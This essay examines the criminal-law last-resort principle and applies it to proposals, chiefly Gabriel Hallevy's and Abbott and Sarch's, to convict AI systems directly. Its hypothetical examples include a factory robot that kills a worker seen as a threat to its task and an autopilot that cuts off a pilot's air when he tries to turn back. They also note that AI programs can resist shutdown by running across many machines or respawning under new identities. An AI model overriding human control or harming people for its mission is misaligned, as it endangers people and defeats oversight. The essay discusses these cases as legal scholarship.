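# The last-resort principle of criminal law (ultima ratio) and proposals to criminalize AI

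## What does it mean to say that criminal law should be the last resort?

Under the last-resort principle, a legislature should criminalize conduct only if milder measures would not protect people well enough. Lawyers often call the principle *ultima ratio*, and Dutch lawyers call it *ultimum remedium*. It is mainly a continental European principle. Sakari Melander (2013), in *Ultima Ratio in European Criminal Law*, traces it to the criminal theory of the 1800s, perhaps earlier, and connects it with the Enlightenment wish to restrain criminal law as a repressive institution. Jannemieke Ouwerkerk (2012), in *Criminalisation as a Last Resort*, recounts that during the debates over the Dutch Criminal Code of 1886, the minister of justice already held that the state should turn to criminal law only where civil law, administrative law and non-legal responses were inadequate.

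Textbooks endorse the principle far more readily than parliaments follow it. Ouwerkerk notes that in 2010 alone the Netherlands criminalized squatting and sex with animals, among other conduct. In 2002, more than thirty Dutch scholars protested that government plans were likely to violate this and other principles. The justice minister complained in response that jurists were not always willing to reconsider their foundations. More recently, theorists have raised the principle against proposals to punish AI systems, and it is also relevant to proposals to ban the development of dangerous AI.

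### What sets a criminal sanction apart

The last-resort principle makes sense only if criminal sanctions are in some respect worse than the alternatives. Imprisonment and censure set criminal sanctions apart.

Imprisonment is more clearly severe than a fine. In *Criminalization as Last Resort (Ultima Ratio)* (2005), the Swedish criminal lawyer Nils Jareborg points out that loss of liberty is grossly intrusive in itself, and that any but a very short sentence can damage family and working life beyond repair. He is more cautious about fines. Regulators can impose administrative sanctions (fines, bans or orders) without a criminal conviction, and in Sweden these fines are often heavier than criminal ones, although the procedural safeguards are weaker. In his argument, Jareborg therefore takes punishment to mean imprisonment or something worse.

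A criminal conviction expresses censure, an official condemnation separate from the penalty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Criminal Law*, a guilty verdict conveys, even before sentencing, that the conduct reflects badly on the person convicted, which a civil judgment need not do. The encyclopedia's older entry of the same title (2002) illustrates the difference with two payments of £1,000, one in damages and one as a fine. The damages serve their purpose even if an insurer pays them, whereas the court means the fine to hurt the offender. German lawyers accordingly distinguish regulatory violations, including many traffic violations, from crimes proper. A conviction also leaves a criminal record, which can prevent a person from voting, practising a profession or entering another country.

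The *actus reus* of a crime is its outward act, such as taking someone's property. The *mens rea* is the state of mind that must go with the act, such as intent or recklessness (knowingly running an unjustified risk). An endangerment offence, such as dangerous driving, is the crime of creating a risk, whether or not harm follows.

### The German principle and its English cousin

Jareborg reports two standard German statements of the principle. Claus Roxin takes the purpose of criminal law to be protecting *Rechtsgüter*, the interests and values that the law recognizes as worth protecting. He regards criminal law as only one means to that end, which the state may use only where private lawsuits, administrative solutions and non-criminal sanctions fail. Günter Stratenwerth argues that punishment is usually the state's most severe intrusion into a person's rights, so the state should reserve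 it for cases where private and administrative law fail.

Both writers call criminal law subsidiary, meaning that it only supplements the protection given by other law, and "subsidiarity" is often used as another name for the last-resort principle. (In European Union law, the word also means that the Union should act only where its member states cannot do the job well enough.) Both also call criminal law fragmentary, because it protects only some interests. Karl Binding coined that expression. According to Melander, he thought this fragmentary character was necessary to limit what the state may punish, while Jareborg reports that he considered it a serious deficiency. The term only describes criminal law, since even a legal system that rejected the last-resort principle could not prosecute every harmful breach of contract.

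The most authoritative judicial statement of the last-resort principle comes from an abortion case, the German Constitutional Court's (Bundesverfassungsgericht) *Judgment of 25 February 1975*. A German statute of June 1974 had removed the criminal penalty for abortions that a physician performed, with the woman's consent, in the first twelve weeks of pregnancy. The statute relied on counselling instead of punishment to protect unborn life. Members of parliament and five state governments challenged it, and the court struck down the exemption to the extent that it covered abortions without a justification that the constitution recognizes.

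In reaching that result, the court described criminal provisions as the "ultima ratio" among the legislature's tools. It derived the need for restraint from proportionality, the requirement that a state measure be no more intrusive than its goal needs and justifies. The court held that prevention comes before repression, and that a legislature may express its disapproval of abortion by means other than punishment, provided that all its measures together give real protection. But it also concluded from the same principle that the legislature *must* use criminal law if nothing else protects life effectively. The court called this a relative duty to punish because it arises only when all other means are inadequate.

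Defenders of the statute argued that the threat of punishment did not stop women determined to end a pregnancy, and that it frightened away from counselling the women whom a counsellor might have persuaded. The court replied that the mere existence of a criminal provision shapes how people think and act, and that if the threat vanished, citizens would infer that abortion was morally acceptable. It added that the interest was too valuable to permit experiments. Roxin would require the legislature to show that milder means fail, whereas the court, with life at stake, wanted assurance that they would succeed. Jareborg remarks that the court wavered between a duty to criminalize and a duty not to, and cared mostly about the former.

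English-language theory has no exact equivalent of ultima ratio. The nearest is the minimalism of the English criminal lawyer Andrew Ashworth, who wants lawmakers to keep the criminal law to a minimum. He wants them to assess the likely impact, efficacy and side effects of criminalizing something before they do so, and whether other forms of regulation could tackle the problem. Ouwerkerk counts last resort as a component of this minimalism, but the American philosopher Douglas Husak notes in *Applying Ultima Ratio* (2005) that Ashworth never explicitly endorses it. Husak's caution seems right, because a legislature could make the assessment Ashworth wants without treating punishment as a last resort.

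### Does the principle add anything of its own?

Jareborg grants that every respectable textbook invokes the principle, but he thinks its usual form is close to empty. He regards it as a principle of legislative ethics, not of constitutional law, and asks whether it gives legislators any guidance they do not already get from other sources.

To call punishment the last resort is to suppose an order of resorts. Jareborg had never seen a comprehensive account of one, and he offers only a sketch:

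1. No interference by the state at all, which is the starting presumption.
2. Aid, support, care, insurance and licensing.
3. Coercive measures that are not sanctions.
4. Private-law sanctions, which may be preferable to administrative ones.
5. Administrative sanctions.
6. Punishment.

He then sets the order aside and collects the legitimate reasons for and against criminalizing something. He finds six kinds.

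The first is blameworthiness, or "penal value". It depends on the interest at stake, on whether the conduct harms that interest, endangers it or merely breaches a safety rule, and on the person's culpability. Jareborg rejects adding up harms across offenders, so shoplifting is not a serious crime even though shoplifters together cause enormous losses.

The next argument is need, which applies only if less intrusive or less costly means would not give adequate protection. Jareborg finds this a weak reason for criminalizing, because the goals of criminal laws are unclear and little is known about what a given law achieves. He thinks need works better as an argument against criminalizing. Where potential offenders are few and easy to identify, as in some areas of economic crime, the state may be able to control them individually without a criminal law. He firmly rejects the claim that a society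 needs a crime to send a message, a use of punishment that he thinks corrupts the system.

Arguments from moderation and inefficiency count only against criminalizing. A penalty may be too severe for the wrong or for the goal, and a ban may fail because detection is unlikely, because prosecutors cannot prove the elements of the offence, or because the public will disregard it. Control costs can count for or against criminalizing. Alternatives to punishment sometimes need far more resources, but a ban can overload the courts, or raise prices on an illegal market and so cause further crime. The last kind of argument concerns victims, who can more easily obtain vindication and compensation when the state investigates and prosecutes for them.

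Jareborg condenses the six into three principles. Under the *penal value principle*, legislators should criminalize only conduct that is significantly blameworthy, and the more blameworthy it is, the stronger the case for criminalizing it. The *utility principle* covers need, inefficiency and control costs, which bear on whether criminalizing does more good than harm. The *humanity principle* covers moderation, the victim's interests and some of the control costs.

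The last-resort principle adds no requirement of its own under either of two readings. If it requires that the state's means not be excessive for its goal, it repeats proportionality. If it sums up the three principles, it amounts to the maxim *in dubio pro libertate* ("when in doubt, for liberty"), which Jareborg takes to mean only that the reasons for criminalizing must clearly outweigh the reasons against.

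On one reading, the principle has content of its own because it allows a legislature to criminalize conduct only after trying other measures and seeing them fail. Jareborg follows Lech Gardocki in calling this requirement unrealistic. Legislators often turn to criminal law after other measures have disappointed them, but they are seldom eager to keep testing alternatives. It would also be odd to call the law against murder illegitimate because no society had first tried a milder measure.

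Theorists have always treated last resort as a necessary condition for making something a crime, but Jareborg proposes a sufficient one. In the gravest cases, such as murder, torture, aggravated rape and armed robbery, he argues that the penal value is high enough to decide the matter, and legislators may set aside utility and humanity when they ask whether to criminalize at all. Like the 1975 judgment, this turns a limit on criminal law into a reason to use it, but the court's duty to punish depended on the failure of other means and Jareborg's principle does not. His principle is also of limited use. Hardly anyone doubts that murder should be a crime, and Jareborg himself says that the difficult task is to keep the principle within strict bounds.

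His argument against the usual version shows that the principle is not a separate reason, and that someone who has weighed blame, need, efficacy and cost has nothing further to weigh. But it does not show that legislators do weigh these things, and a rule that prompts them to do so may be worth having.

### Preventing and censuring

Husak is similarly pessimistic, but he starts from the point that we can't tell whether an alternative works as well as criminal law without knowing what criminal law is for.

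Suppose the only purpose of criminal law is prevention, and two jurisdictions differ only in that one makes a certain kind of conduct a crime while the other uses non-criminal means against it. If the conduct is no more common in the second jurisdiction, the last-resort principle implies that criminalizing it in the first is unjustified.

But most theorists believe that criminal law also censures, and an alternative that prevents just as much may not condemn anyone. Husak admits that other rituals of condemnation are imaginable, but he doubts that any acceptable one would work in a large and diverse liberal society, where no other formal mechanism conveys censure as forcefully. So the last-resort principle will almost never justify repealing an offence that exists partly to condemn. It still has some force against wholly preventive offences, and Husak suggests that money laundering may be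 one.

Husak's other objection, which does not depend on censure, is that the choice between two jurisdictions leaves out a third that uses criminal and non-criminal means together, as real jurisdictions do. A state that punishes rape can also make rapists liable in tort, teach students that rape is wrong and offer self-defence courses. In most cases the combination will prevent more harm than either approach alone. Husak argues that no sensible version of the principle would require repealing a law that helps to prevent harm merely because non-criminal means alone would work as well as criminal means alone.

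That seems correct, and it refutes the two-way comparison but not the last-resort principle. The relevant comparison is between the milder measures alone and the same measures plus a new criminal offense, and a legislature can still ask whether the extra prevention is worth the extra imprisonment.

Husak tests his doubts about the principle on the possession of illegal drugs, where it should help if it helps anywhere. He counted about 460,000 drug offenders in American jails and prisons, roughly as many as the entire prison population of 1980. Yet applying the principle runs into a problem at each step. Defenders of the ban such as James Q. Wilson regard dependency on certain drugs as a moral issue, and if the offence exists partly to condemn users, no alternative will replace it. Critics deny that users deserve censure, but they can object to the ban on that ground without the last-resort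 principle.

If the offence of drug possession is purely preventive, it must aim to prevent something that follows possession, since possession by itself harms almost no one. That could be drug use, but Husak observes that 80 or 90 million living Americans had tried an illegal drug and were, as a group, hard to tell from those who had not. If the real target is the harm that sometimes follows use, a ban may increase that harm, for instance by moving users from one drug to a more dangerous one. Drugs may also be an exception to Husak's own rule that combined measures prevent most. Some adolescents want drugs because they are forbidden, and a prison record makes it harder to find work and housing, which may push people back to drugs. Husak does not claim to know how large these effects are. He concludes that the last-resort principle will do little to shrink an overgrown criminal law, but not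 that theorists should drop it.

The current Stanford Encyclopedia entry discusses a rule that avoids part of this difficulty. Under the *harm prevention principle*, a legislature may criminalize conduct only if doing so is necessary to prevent harm and does not cause harm disproportionate to the harm it prevents. The principle considers the effects of the law as a whole, so a ban on guns can satisfy it even though many owners would never have hurt anyone. A ban on a risky drug can fail the test if it enriches gangs and keeps users away from doctors. This matters a good deal for endangerment offences, which apply even to people whose conduct happened to do no harm.

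### The constitutional reading

The Finnish jurist Kaarlo Tuori (2013), in *Ultima Ratio as a Constitutional Principle*, answers Jareborg using two concepts familiar to constitutional lawyers, necessity and proportionality. When a state restricts a fundamental right, courts in the German tradition apply four tests. The measure must pursue a legitimate aim and be effective in promoting it. It must be necessary, meaning that no less restrictive measure would suffice. Finally, its benefits must outweigh the harm to the right, a test called proportionality in the strict sense.

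Tuori sees no reason to exempt criminal law from these tests, since prison restricts personal liberty and a fine restricts property. The tests bind legislatures as well as police officers and judges, because creating a crime also restricts rights. In Finland, a parliamentary committee that reviews bills stated in 1997 that a new crime must meet a pressing social need and that lawmakers must consider whether something less harsh would achieve the same purpose. On this view, the last-resort principle is the necessity test applied to crimes.

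Tuori and Jareborg agree more than Tuori's framing suggests. Jareborg had already said that the last-resort principle adds nothing if it derives from proportionality, and Tuori derives it from proportionality. Tuori adds that the principle can have legal force, and not just serve as good advice, where a constitution protects rights and some body reviews statutes. Melander also treats it as a legal principle, while conceding that others think it merely political.

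Constitutional status has a price, because other constitutional principles push towards punishment. Tuori examines three:

- *The state's duty to protect.* If rights to life and bodily integrity also hold between private persons, the state must guard each person against the others, and sometimes only a criminal law will do. The 1975 judgment rests on this reasoning. Tuori is uneasy about the further step of treating collective security as a fundamental right, since a power that rights were meant to restrain then becomes one of the things rights require.
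- *Precaution.* This principle comes from European environmental law and favours action against risks before they materialize. Tuori sees it spreading into criminal law, above all in offences connected with terrorism, though he considers its constitutional status unsettled. New risks can always be found, so it has no natural stopping point.
- *Effectiveness.* European Union law must work in practice inside the member states. In a case about environmental offences the Union's Court of Justice accepted that its legislature could require criminal penalties where they were essential to that end. Tuori's worry is that criminal law then becomes one policy instrument among others.

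The Council of the European Union nonetheless adopted the last-resort principle in 2009 for its own deliberations on criminal law, and the European Commission repeated it in 2011. But Ouwerkerk read the preambles of the Union's criminal measures and found no sign in most of them that anyone had asked why the conduct should be a crime.

### Four questions for a proposed crime

Stripped of the disputes about its status, the principle leaves a legislator with four questions.

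1. *Is the conduct blameworthy enough?* A conviction censures, so the conduct must deserve censure. For an endangerment offence the answer depends on how grave the risk is and on what the person knew about it.
2. *Would a milder measure protect as well?* After Husak, the fair comparison sets the milder measures alone against the same measures with a crime added. If the crime is meant to condemn as well as prevent, the alternative must do that too.
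3. *Would a criminal ban work?* It may not, if offenders are hard to detect, if the offence is hard to prove, or if people turn to something worse.
4. *Are its costs acceptable?* They include the harm to those punished and their families, the resources that enforcement consumes, and the freedom that everyone else gives up.

The answers will often be uncertain, and the outcome then depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. The German theorist Ernst-Walter Hanack wanted legislators to produce evidence that a criminal law is necessary, just as a court needs proof of guilt before it convicts. The judges who ruled in 1975 put the burden on those who wanted to do without punishment, because the possible loss was so grave.

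## How does Gabriel Hallevy argue that an AI system can commit a crime?

In *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), the Israeli criminal lawyer Gabriel Hallevy proposed three models for assigning guilt when an AI system does something that would be a crime if a person did it. In *Criminal Behavior and Accountability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a doctoral survey of more than a hundred works in English, German and Italian, Alice Giannini calls him the predecessor of almost all later discussion about punishing AI systems.

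Hallevy's article opens with the death of a 37-year-old Japanese worker, killed by a robot in a motorcycle factory in 1981. Relying on a 2009 article by Yueh-Hsuan Weng and colleagues, he writes that the robot wrongly identified the man as a threat to its task, calculated that the best way to remove the threat was to push him into a neighbouring machine, did so, and went back to work. He asks who should answer for the killing. Hallevy assumes much of what he needs to prove, since a factory robot of 1981 could hardly have identified a threat or compared ways of removing it, but his question is a fair one to ask about machines that can.

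### Three models

Under the *perpetration-via-another* model, the AI system is an innocent agent that the real offender uses as a tool. Hallevy's example is a programmer who writes software that makes a factory robot burn the factory down at night. The programmer is guilty of arson, even though the robot sets the fire. The offender can also be a user, such as an owner who orders a household robot to attack intruders.

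The *natural-probable-consequence* model covers people who did not intend the crime that occurred but should have foreseen it. Suppose an automatic pilot is programmed to protect the mission. When the human pilot tries to turn back because of a storm, the software treats this as a threat to the mission and cuts off the pilot's air supply. The programmer did not intend the killing, but is guilty of a negligence offence if a reasonable programmer would have foreseen it. Hallevy is stricter with people who planned another crime. If someone builds a system to commit one offence and it also commits a different one, he would hold that person responsible for both, much as many legal systems treat accomplices.

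Both of these models are ways to punish people, and a lawyer can accept them without believing that a machine can be guilty. Only the *direct liability* model, which makes the AI system itself criminally liable, is a proposal to punish AI. Hallevy would apply it in addition to the liability of any people involved.

### Finding guilt in a machine

Hallevy argues that an AI system can be directly liable for a crime. He holds that criminal liability requires only an actus reus and a mens rea, whether the defendant is a human being, a corporation or an AI system, and he thinks an AI system can have both. Under this test, a spider that bites someone is not liable because it has no mens rea, and a parrot that repeats an insult is not liable because it lacks the state of mind that defamation requires.

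The outward act is easier to establish than the mental element, mens rea. Many lawyers define an act as a willed bodily movement, which excludes machines if machines have no will. In *Liability for Crimes Involving Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Hallevy (2015) drops the will from the definition and counts any physical performance that is expressed in the outside world. Under this definition, a robot arm that strikes someone has acted. Very simple machines can also act in this sense, but that barely weakens the argument as long as mens rea separates the machines that can commit crimes from those that can't.

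To establish mens rea, Hallevy must show that an AI system has awareness and, for some crimes, intent. Giannini explains that Hallevy divides awareness into taking in facts through the senses and combining them into a general picture. Hallevy gives the example of a robot guard that detects a movement, asks the figure to identify itself, and checks the face, voice and answer against its memory. A human guard does the same.

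Intent is harder to establish, and Hallevy relies on a rule of evidence to do it. Courts cannot look into a defendant's mind, so they presume that people intend a result if they act knowingly and foresee it as very probable. A chess program can estimate that a move will very probably win and choose it for that reason. If a system similarly estimates that an action will very probably kill someone, and takes that action, Hallevy applies the presumption to it. He also argues that machines can be negligent. With an expert's help, a court would ask whether the system was unaware of a fact, whether it has the general ability to become aware of such facts, and whether a reasonable person could have been aware of this one. A diagnostic program that misreads a patient's symptoms could then be guilty of negligent homicide.

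The Italian criminal lawyer Alberto Cappellini calls this a sleight of hand that proves only an appearance of intent. He has a point, because the presumption helps a court decide what a human defendant intended and takes for granted that humans have intentions. It was never a test for whether something has intentions. Hallevy could answer that courts have only outward evidence about humans too, but judges can also compare other humans' minds with their own.

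### Corporations and penalties

Many states convict corporations of crimes, even though corporations have no bodies or feelings. Hallevy recalls that people once feared corporations' power to commit crimes, and that this fear receded once corporations became subject to criminal law. He thinks people fear AI for a similar reason, and that subjecting AI to criminal law would reduce that fear too. In 2010 he saw no substantive legal difference between the criminal liability of a corporation and that of an AI system.

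Hallevy also uses the comparison with corporations to suggest how to punish software. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) quote his claim that criminal law decided decades ago that a corporation possesses life, freedom and a body. Courts cannot lock up a company, so they look for a penalty with the same significance. For AI, Hallevy likewise asks what a penalty takes from a human being, what the AI system has that corresponds to it, and how a court could take that away.

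| Penalty | What it takes from a person | Hallevy's equivalent for an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Life | Deleting the software that controls the system |
| Prison | Liberty | Putting the system out of use for a fixed period |
| Community service | Labour | Making the system work for the community |
| Fine | Money | Payment from the system's own property, or work if it has none |

However, an owner can delete a program, or switch it off for a month, without a trial. A conviction would add censure, but Hallevy relies little on censure. According to Giannini, Hallevy considers retribution and deterrence useless against machines, though not against the people involved in the offence. He bases the case for punishing machines on incapacitation and on rehabilitation, which here means improving what the system has learned.

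### From possible to necessary

If every step of this argument works, a legal system could convict an AI system without contradicting itself. Hallevy draws a stronger conclusion in the preface to his 2015 book. He concedes that perhaps nobody should impose criminal liability on machines, but he describes such liability as an "odd consequence" that is inevitable unless the basic definitions of criminal law change.

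Criminal liability for an AI system isn't inevitable, even if it meets the elements of an offence, because those elements determine when a defendant is guilty, not who can be a defendant. Legal systems had to decide separately whether corporations could be defendants, and they reached different answers. In 2001, Italy introduced a form of corporate liability that it classes as administrative, although criminal courts impose it and a senior person must have committed a listed offence. The definitions of those offences did not settle whether the company itself should be criminally liable.

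The last-resort principle requires showing that punishment is needed, and the elements don't show that either. Someone who deliberately breaks a contract to ruin a competitor has acted with a guilty enough state of mind that a legislature could make the breach a crime, but this is not evidence that a lawsuit for damages would be inadequate.

Hallevy does not seem to discuss the last-resort principle at any length. The headings of his 2015 book cover conduct, causation, awareness, intent, negligence, strict liability, defences and the purposes of punishment, but not the last-resort principle or alternatives to criminal law, though he may touch on these in passing. He treats incapacitation as a last resort for systems that cannot improve by learning, but this only ranks penalties after a conviction.

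A related criticism comes from someone who also wants to punish robots. Hu (2019), in *Robot Criminals*, objects that Hallevy does not explain why the state should use criminal law against robots in the first place. In her view, he assumes that once corporations are liable, extending liability to robots needs little justification. She also finds him vague about which robots he means. Her own proposal covers only "smart robots", which must meet three conditions:

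1. The robot has algorithms that can make non-trivial moral decisions, meaning choices between actions that ordinary people might consider right or wrong.
2. It can communicate these decisions to humans, including the alternatives it had and the weight it gave to each.
3. It has permission to act on its environment without immediate human supervision.

Hu then gives reasons for punishing such a robot. A conviction would censure the wrong even when no human is at fault, and it would bring the victims emotional relief. It would also help investigators find any guilty humans, because innocent ones would have a reason to cooperate. Manufacturers and users would install safeguards to avoid losing the robot to a penalty.

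These are at least the right kind of reasons, since each refers to something punishment is supposed to achieve. The appeal to victims' feelings is the least convincing. Christina Mulligan, who bases her whole case on it, would let victims take the robot into a field and hit it with a baseball bat, which might well satisfy them but would not require a criminal court.

### What is different about a corporation?

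Hallevy's best reply to the last-resort objection is to press the comparison between AI and corporations. States prosecute corporations even though they already license, inspect and sue them. Bar News' *Machina Sapiens Criminalis* reports that the Australian Law Reform Commission reviewed 25 federal statutes in 2019 and identified 2,898 offences that could apply to corporations. The commission described corporate criminal responsibility as a small part of a much broader system of regulation. If that regulation does not make the offences illegitimate, anyone who invokes the last-resort principle against punishing AI has to explain what makes AI different.

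The last-resort principle is also a weaker objection to Hallevy's proposal because he is not asking for a new crime. Killing people is already illegal, and theorists usually apply the principle to new crimes. The principle also exists largely because punishment is so hard on the person punished, but if an AI system feels nothing, deleting it is hard only on its owner.

I think the point about new crimes is the weaker of the two.

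Punishing a new class of defendants extends criminal law just as a new offence does, and Giannini applies the last-resort principle to new agents as well as new conduct. The point about suffering is stronger, and it means that the case for restraint has to rest on other harms, such as the owner's loss, the expense of trials, and the risk that censure loses its meaning when courts direct it at software.

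The usual answer to the comparison with corporations is that corporations consist of people. A fine costs those people money and gives them a reason to run the company differently. The philosopher Peter Asaro adds that a fine takes away the money a corporation exists to make, whereas a robot may not care about anything. Giannini agrees that AI systems have neither funds nor a profit motive, and concludes that fining them would be useless and that harsher measures would affect the people behind them only indirectly.

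That difference is real, but it is one of degree, because a company that loses a profitable AI system to a court order also loses money. A critic of Hallevy can instead accept the comparison and argue that many of those 2,898 offences may also fail the last-resort principle. Their number reflects what legislatures have done, which the principle's defenders have long criticized.

### "Cannot be punished" and "need not be punished"

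Continental critics of direct liability raise two objections that are easy to confuse. The culpability objection is that an AI system cannot deserve blame, while the necessity objection is that the state does not need to punish it, whether or not it deserves blame.

Culpability is the main objection in the German and Italian literature. Gless, Silverman and Weigend, in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?*, hold that a culpable agent must be able to reflect on its past acts and judge them by a moral standard. Gerhard Seher denies that a machine even acts in the legal sense, because it cannot grasp a norm and let the norm guide its decision. Ivan Salvadori considers it a sufficient objection that the Italian constitution makes criminal responsibility personal. Giannini, who does not support Hallevy either, complains that such scholars dismiss Hallevy too easily.

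Some of these claims are also out of date. Seher wrote in 2016 that humans can address intelligent agents only in binary code. People now give AI systems rules in ordinary language, and the systems apply and discuss them. It remains disputed whether a system that can discuss a rule also understands a reproach for breaking it. Gless and colleagues accept that their conclusion could change if engineers built machines capable of moral evaluation.

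Fewer scholars object that criminalizing AI is unnecessary. Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor think holding AI systems criminally responsible would be possible but "unneeded". Outside the continental tradition, Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch likewise think punishing AI is theoretically coherent but a bad idea, because less disruptive alternatives exist. Dafni Lima makes both objections. She denies that AI systems act voluntarily and thinks softer measures, such as administrative sanctions, may suit the problem better.

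Either objection can fail while the other holds. If engineers build a machine that is a genuine moral agent, the culpability objection fails, but regulators may still be able to control the machine without convicting it. The necessity objection fails if regulation does not work, but machines that are still incapable of guilt would not deserve the censure of a conviction. Only the necessity objection applies the last-resort principle as theorists usually state it.

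Few participants in this debate name the principle. Hörnle's *The Challenges of Human Robot Interaction for Substantive Criminal Law* mentions ultima ratio, but in connection with prohibitions such as a ban on certain types of robots. Giannini does apply it to punishing AI, and judges that criminalizing AI systems currently looks like the most expensive option compared with administrative or civil law. She adds that punishing them could satisfy the principle if future systems gravely threatened collective goods. Such a threat would be a reason to stop the system, but proponents of punishment would still have to show that stopping it requires a conviction.

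## Could milder measures do the work of punishing an AI system?

Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, come closest to applying a last-resort test to direct liability. They hold that a state may punish only if no feasible alternative, including doing nothing, is better. They cite Husak for the view that criminal law should be a last resort, though Husak expects little of that principle. They defend direct liability against most of the usual objections but ultimately reject it.

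### Crimes without a criminal

In 2015 a Swiss gallery exhibited the purchases of a program called the Random Darknet Shopper. The program received $100 in bitcoin each week to spend on an online marketplace, and bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. Swiss police seized the program and its purchases, and later returned everything except the Ecstasy.

Abbott and Sarch then imagine a different "Random Shopper" that buys necessities for college dormitories and learns from experience. Its developers at first restrict it to Amazon, but it learns from users that other websites are cheaper and that people understand "necessities" broadly, and it eventually buys Ecstasy. If no reasonable developer could have foreseen this, then no developer intended the purchase, knowingly risked it or was negligent. In another variant, a similar program orders radioactive material to student housing, and students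 die.

They call such a case a *Hard AI Crime*, meaning that an AI caused a harm that would be a crime if a person did it, and investigators can identify no culpable person. They focus on harm that a court could not practicably trace to individuals, perhaps because thousands of people contributed to the software, and harm that results from several small lapses, none serious enough for criminal law. They set aside cases in which a culprit exists but stays hidden, such as the anonymous author of a computer virus, because that problem is older than AI. They expect almost all AI crimes to be traceable to a person, and in 2019 they knew of no high-profile exception.

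### What they grant to Hallevy

Their test for any punishment has three questions:

1. *Benefits.* Are there strong enough reasons to punish, chiefly the prevention of harm?
2. *Limits.* Does the punishment respect the limits set by desert and culpability? Nobody should suffer more than their culpability deserves, and the defendant must be capable of culpability at all.
3. *Alternatives.* Is punishment better than civil liability, regulation or doing nothing?

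Peter Asaro argues that punishment can deter only agents that see the similarity between their own choices and those of the agent punished. In reply, Abbott and Sarch accept that AI at the time they wrote would not respond to punishment, but like Hu, they expect the threat of losing a program to make the people behind it more careful. They also agree with Hu that convicting an AI could benefit victims.

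The deterrent benefit doesn't depend on a conviction, however. An owner who fears losing a program has the same reason to be careful whether the threat is a regulator's order or a criminal sentence.

"Punishing Artificial Intelligence: Legal Fiction or Science Fiction", by Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch, offers several answers to the objection that a machine has no guilty mind. Courts could attribute a developer's or user's state of mind to the AI, much as they attribute an employee's to a corporation, but this fails in what Abbott and Sarch call a Hard AI Crime, where no human has a guilty mind to attribute. Legislatures could also create strict liability offences, which require no mens rea. Such offences are usually unjust to human defendants, but Abbott and Sarch see no comparable injustice to a machine without feelings or interests. They worry, however, that convictions without fault would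 weaken the meaning of a conviction.

In their most speculative answer, they define intent by what a system does. Following the philosopher Michael Bratman, they suggest that a self-driving car intends to hit a pedestrian if it looks for ways to make the collision more likely and adjusts its driving accordingly. This improves on Hallevy's presumption, which starts from foresight, because a system can foresee a result without steering towards it. By this test, Random Shopper did intend to buy the drug.

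Abbott and Sarch argue that a good legal system will leave some harms without a culprit, because punishing every momentary lapse of attention or small mistake of priorities would be intolerably invasive. They are answering the objection that some human is always to blame if one looks hard enough. The gap that direct liability is supposed to fill exists partly because legislatures have rightly refrained from criminalizing minor human failings, a point that deserves more attention than Abbott and Sarch give it.

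### The costs of a conviction

The paper's case against punishing AI rests on the costs of punishment, including conceptual confusion. Courts would have to use legal fictions about the mental states of software and hear expert testimony on each type of system, and legislatures would have to adapt the rule that every crime requires a voluntary act.

Convicting an AI may also convey that it is a responsible actor on a par with a human being, which could lead vulnerable users to trust it too much and make other people anxious about their own standing. Another objection is spillover, the harm that a penalty does to innocent people such as the owner of a deleted program. Abbott and Sarch do not think spillover rules out punishment, since imprisoning a parent also harms the children, but they want penalties tailored to limit it.

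The risk that worries them most is *rights creep*, the tendency of rights to multiply over time. A court can try an AI only if the law treats it as a legal person. That status could at first carry only duties, but they fear rights would follow. They cite the American corporation as a precedent. Justice Brandeis warned in 1933 that corporations with too many rights could come to dominate the state, and the Supreme Court has since protected corporate political spending and a company's claim to religious belief.

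Corporations are an imperfect precedent for rights creep, because they could already own property and make contracts, whereas an AI with only duties would start with no rights. Rights creep is also a problem only if the AI systems in question should not have those rights.

### The shopping program, measure by measure

Abbott and Sarch compare punishment with three alternatives: existing law, modest extensions of criminal law aimed at people, and wider civil liability. A fourth alternative is to shut down or retrain the system without convicting it. The measures compare as follows when applied to Random Shopper's purchase of Ecstasy.

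| Measure | What it would achieve | What it would leave undone |
|---|---|---|
| Law as it stands | Police seize the drugs and prosecute anyone who meant the program to buy them | Nobody answers for a purchase that nobody could foresee |
| New criminal duties for people | Someone must test and monitor the program, and risks conviction for neglecting it | Nobody answers if that person did the job properly |
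| Wider civil liability | Anyone harmed by the drugs receives compensation, if necessary without proof of fault | No official condemnation |
| Shutdown or retraining | The program stops buying drugs | No compensation and no condemnation |
| Conviction of the program | Deletion or reprogramming, with official condemnation | No compensation, unless the program or someone behind it has money |

The new criminal duties would fall on a "Responsible Person". The paper considers requiring everyone who builds or uses an AI to register one, but even innocuous software can cause unforeseen harm, so the register would have to cover nearly everything. The paper instead favors a default rule, under which the Responsible Person for a commercial product would be the manufacturer or supplier. For any other AI, it would be the owner, the developer or the user, in that order.

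Civil law also has gaps. A negligence claim requires carelessness, and a product liability claim may fail if the software does not count as a product or has no provable defect. Abbott and Sarch would therefore consider making the Responsible Person pay without proof of fault, or compensating victims from a fund financed by a tax on AI. The United States already compensates people injured by vaccines from a similar fund.

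A shutdown can be either a penalty or a safety measure. Under the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's definition, a measure is punishment only if an authority imposes it for an offence. The Swiss police took the original shopping program out of service without a conviction. In *Discussion Paper on Criminal Liability Related to AI systems*, written for the Council of Europe, a human-rights organization of European states, Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez (2024) consider AI systems unsuitable recipients of punishment, but say that a robot that disobeyed even its built-in orders would have to be shut down and withdrawn from the market. Owners should still be able to contest a shutdown order, because they bear the loss.

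A conviction would not make shutting down an AI system any more effective. Abbott and Sarch expect a court to have trouble deactivating a program that runs on a blockchain, spread across many computers that no one controls. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) raises a related difficulty for proposals to give each AI agent an identity that courts can punish, since someone can create a new instance with a new identity, and it can commit the same crime. In both cases the authorities need technical means of stopping the program, which a conviction does not supply, so a conviction would add only censure.

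### Does the remedy pass the same test?

"Punishing Artificial Intelligence: Legal Fiction or Science Fiction" proposes, as part of its remedy, new negligence offences for the improper design, operation and testing of AI, and criminal penalties for Responsible Persons who neglect their duties. Its introduction calls civil liability generally preferable, but its conclusion puts the new crimes first and uses civil liability to supplement them. The last-resort principle supports the introduction's position, because it allows new crimes only if compensation and administrative sanctions would not protect people well enough. The paper does not try to show this, and it admits that there is no evidence in it that Hard AI Crime is common.

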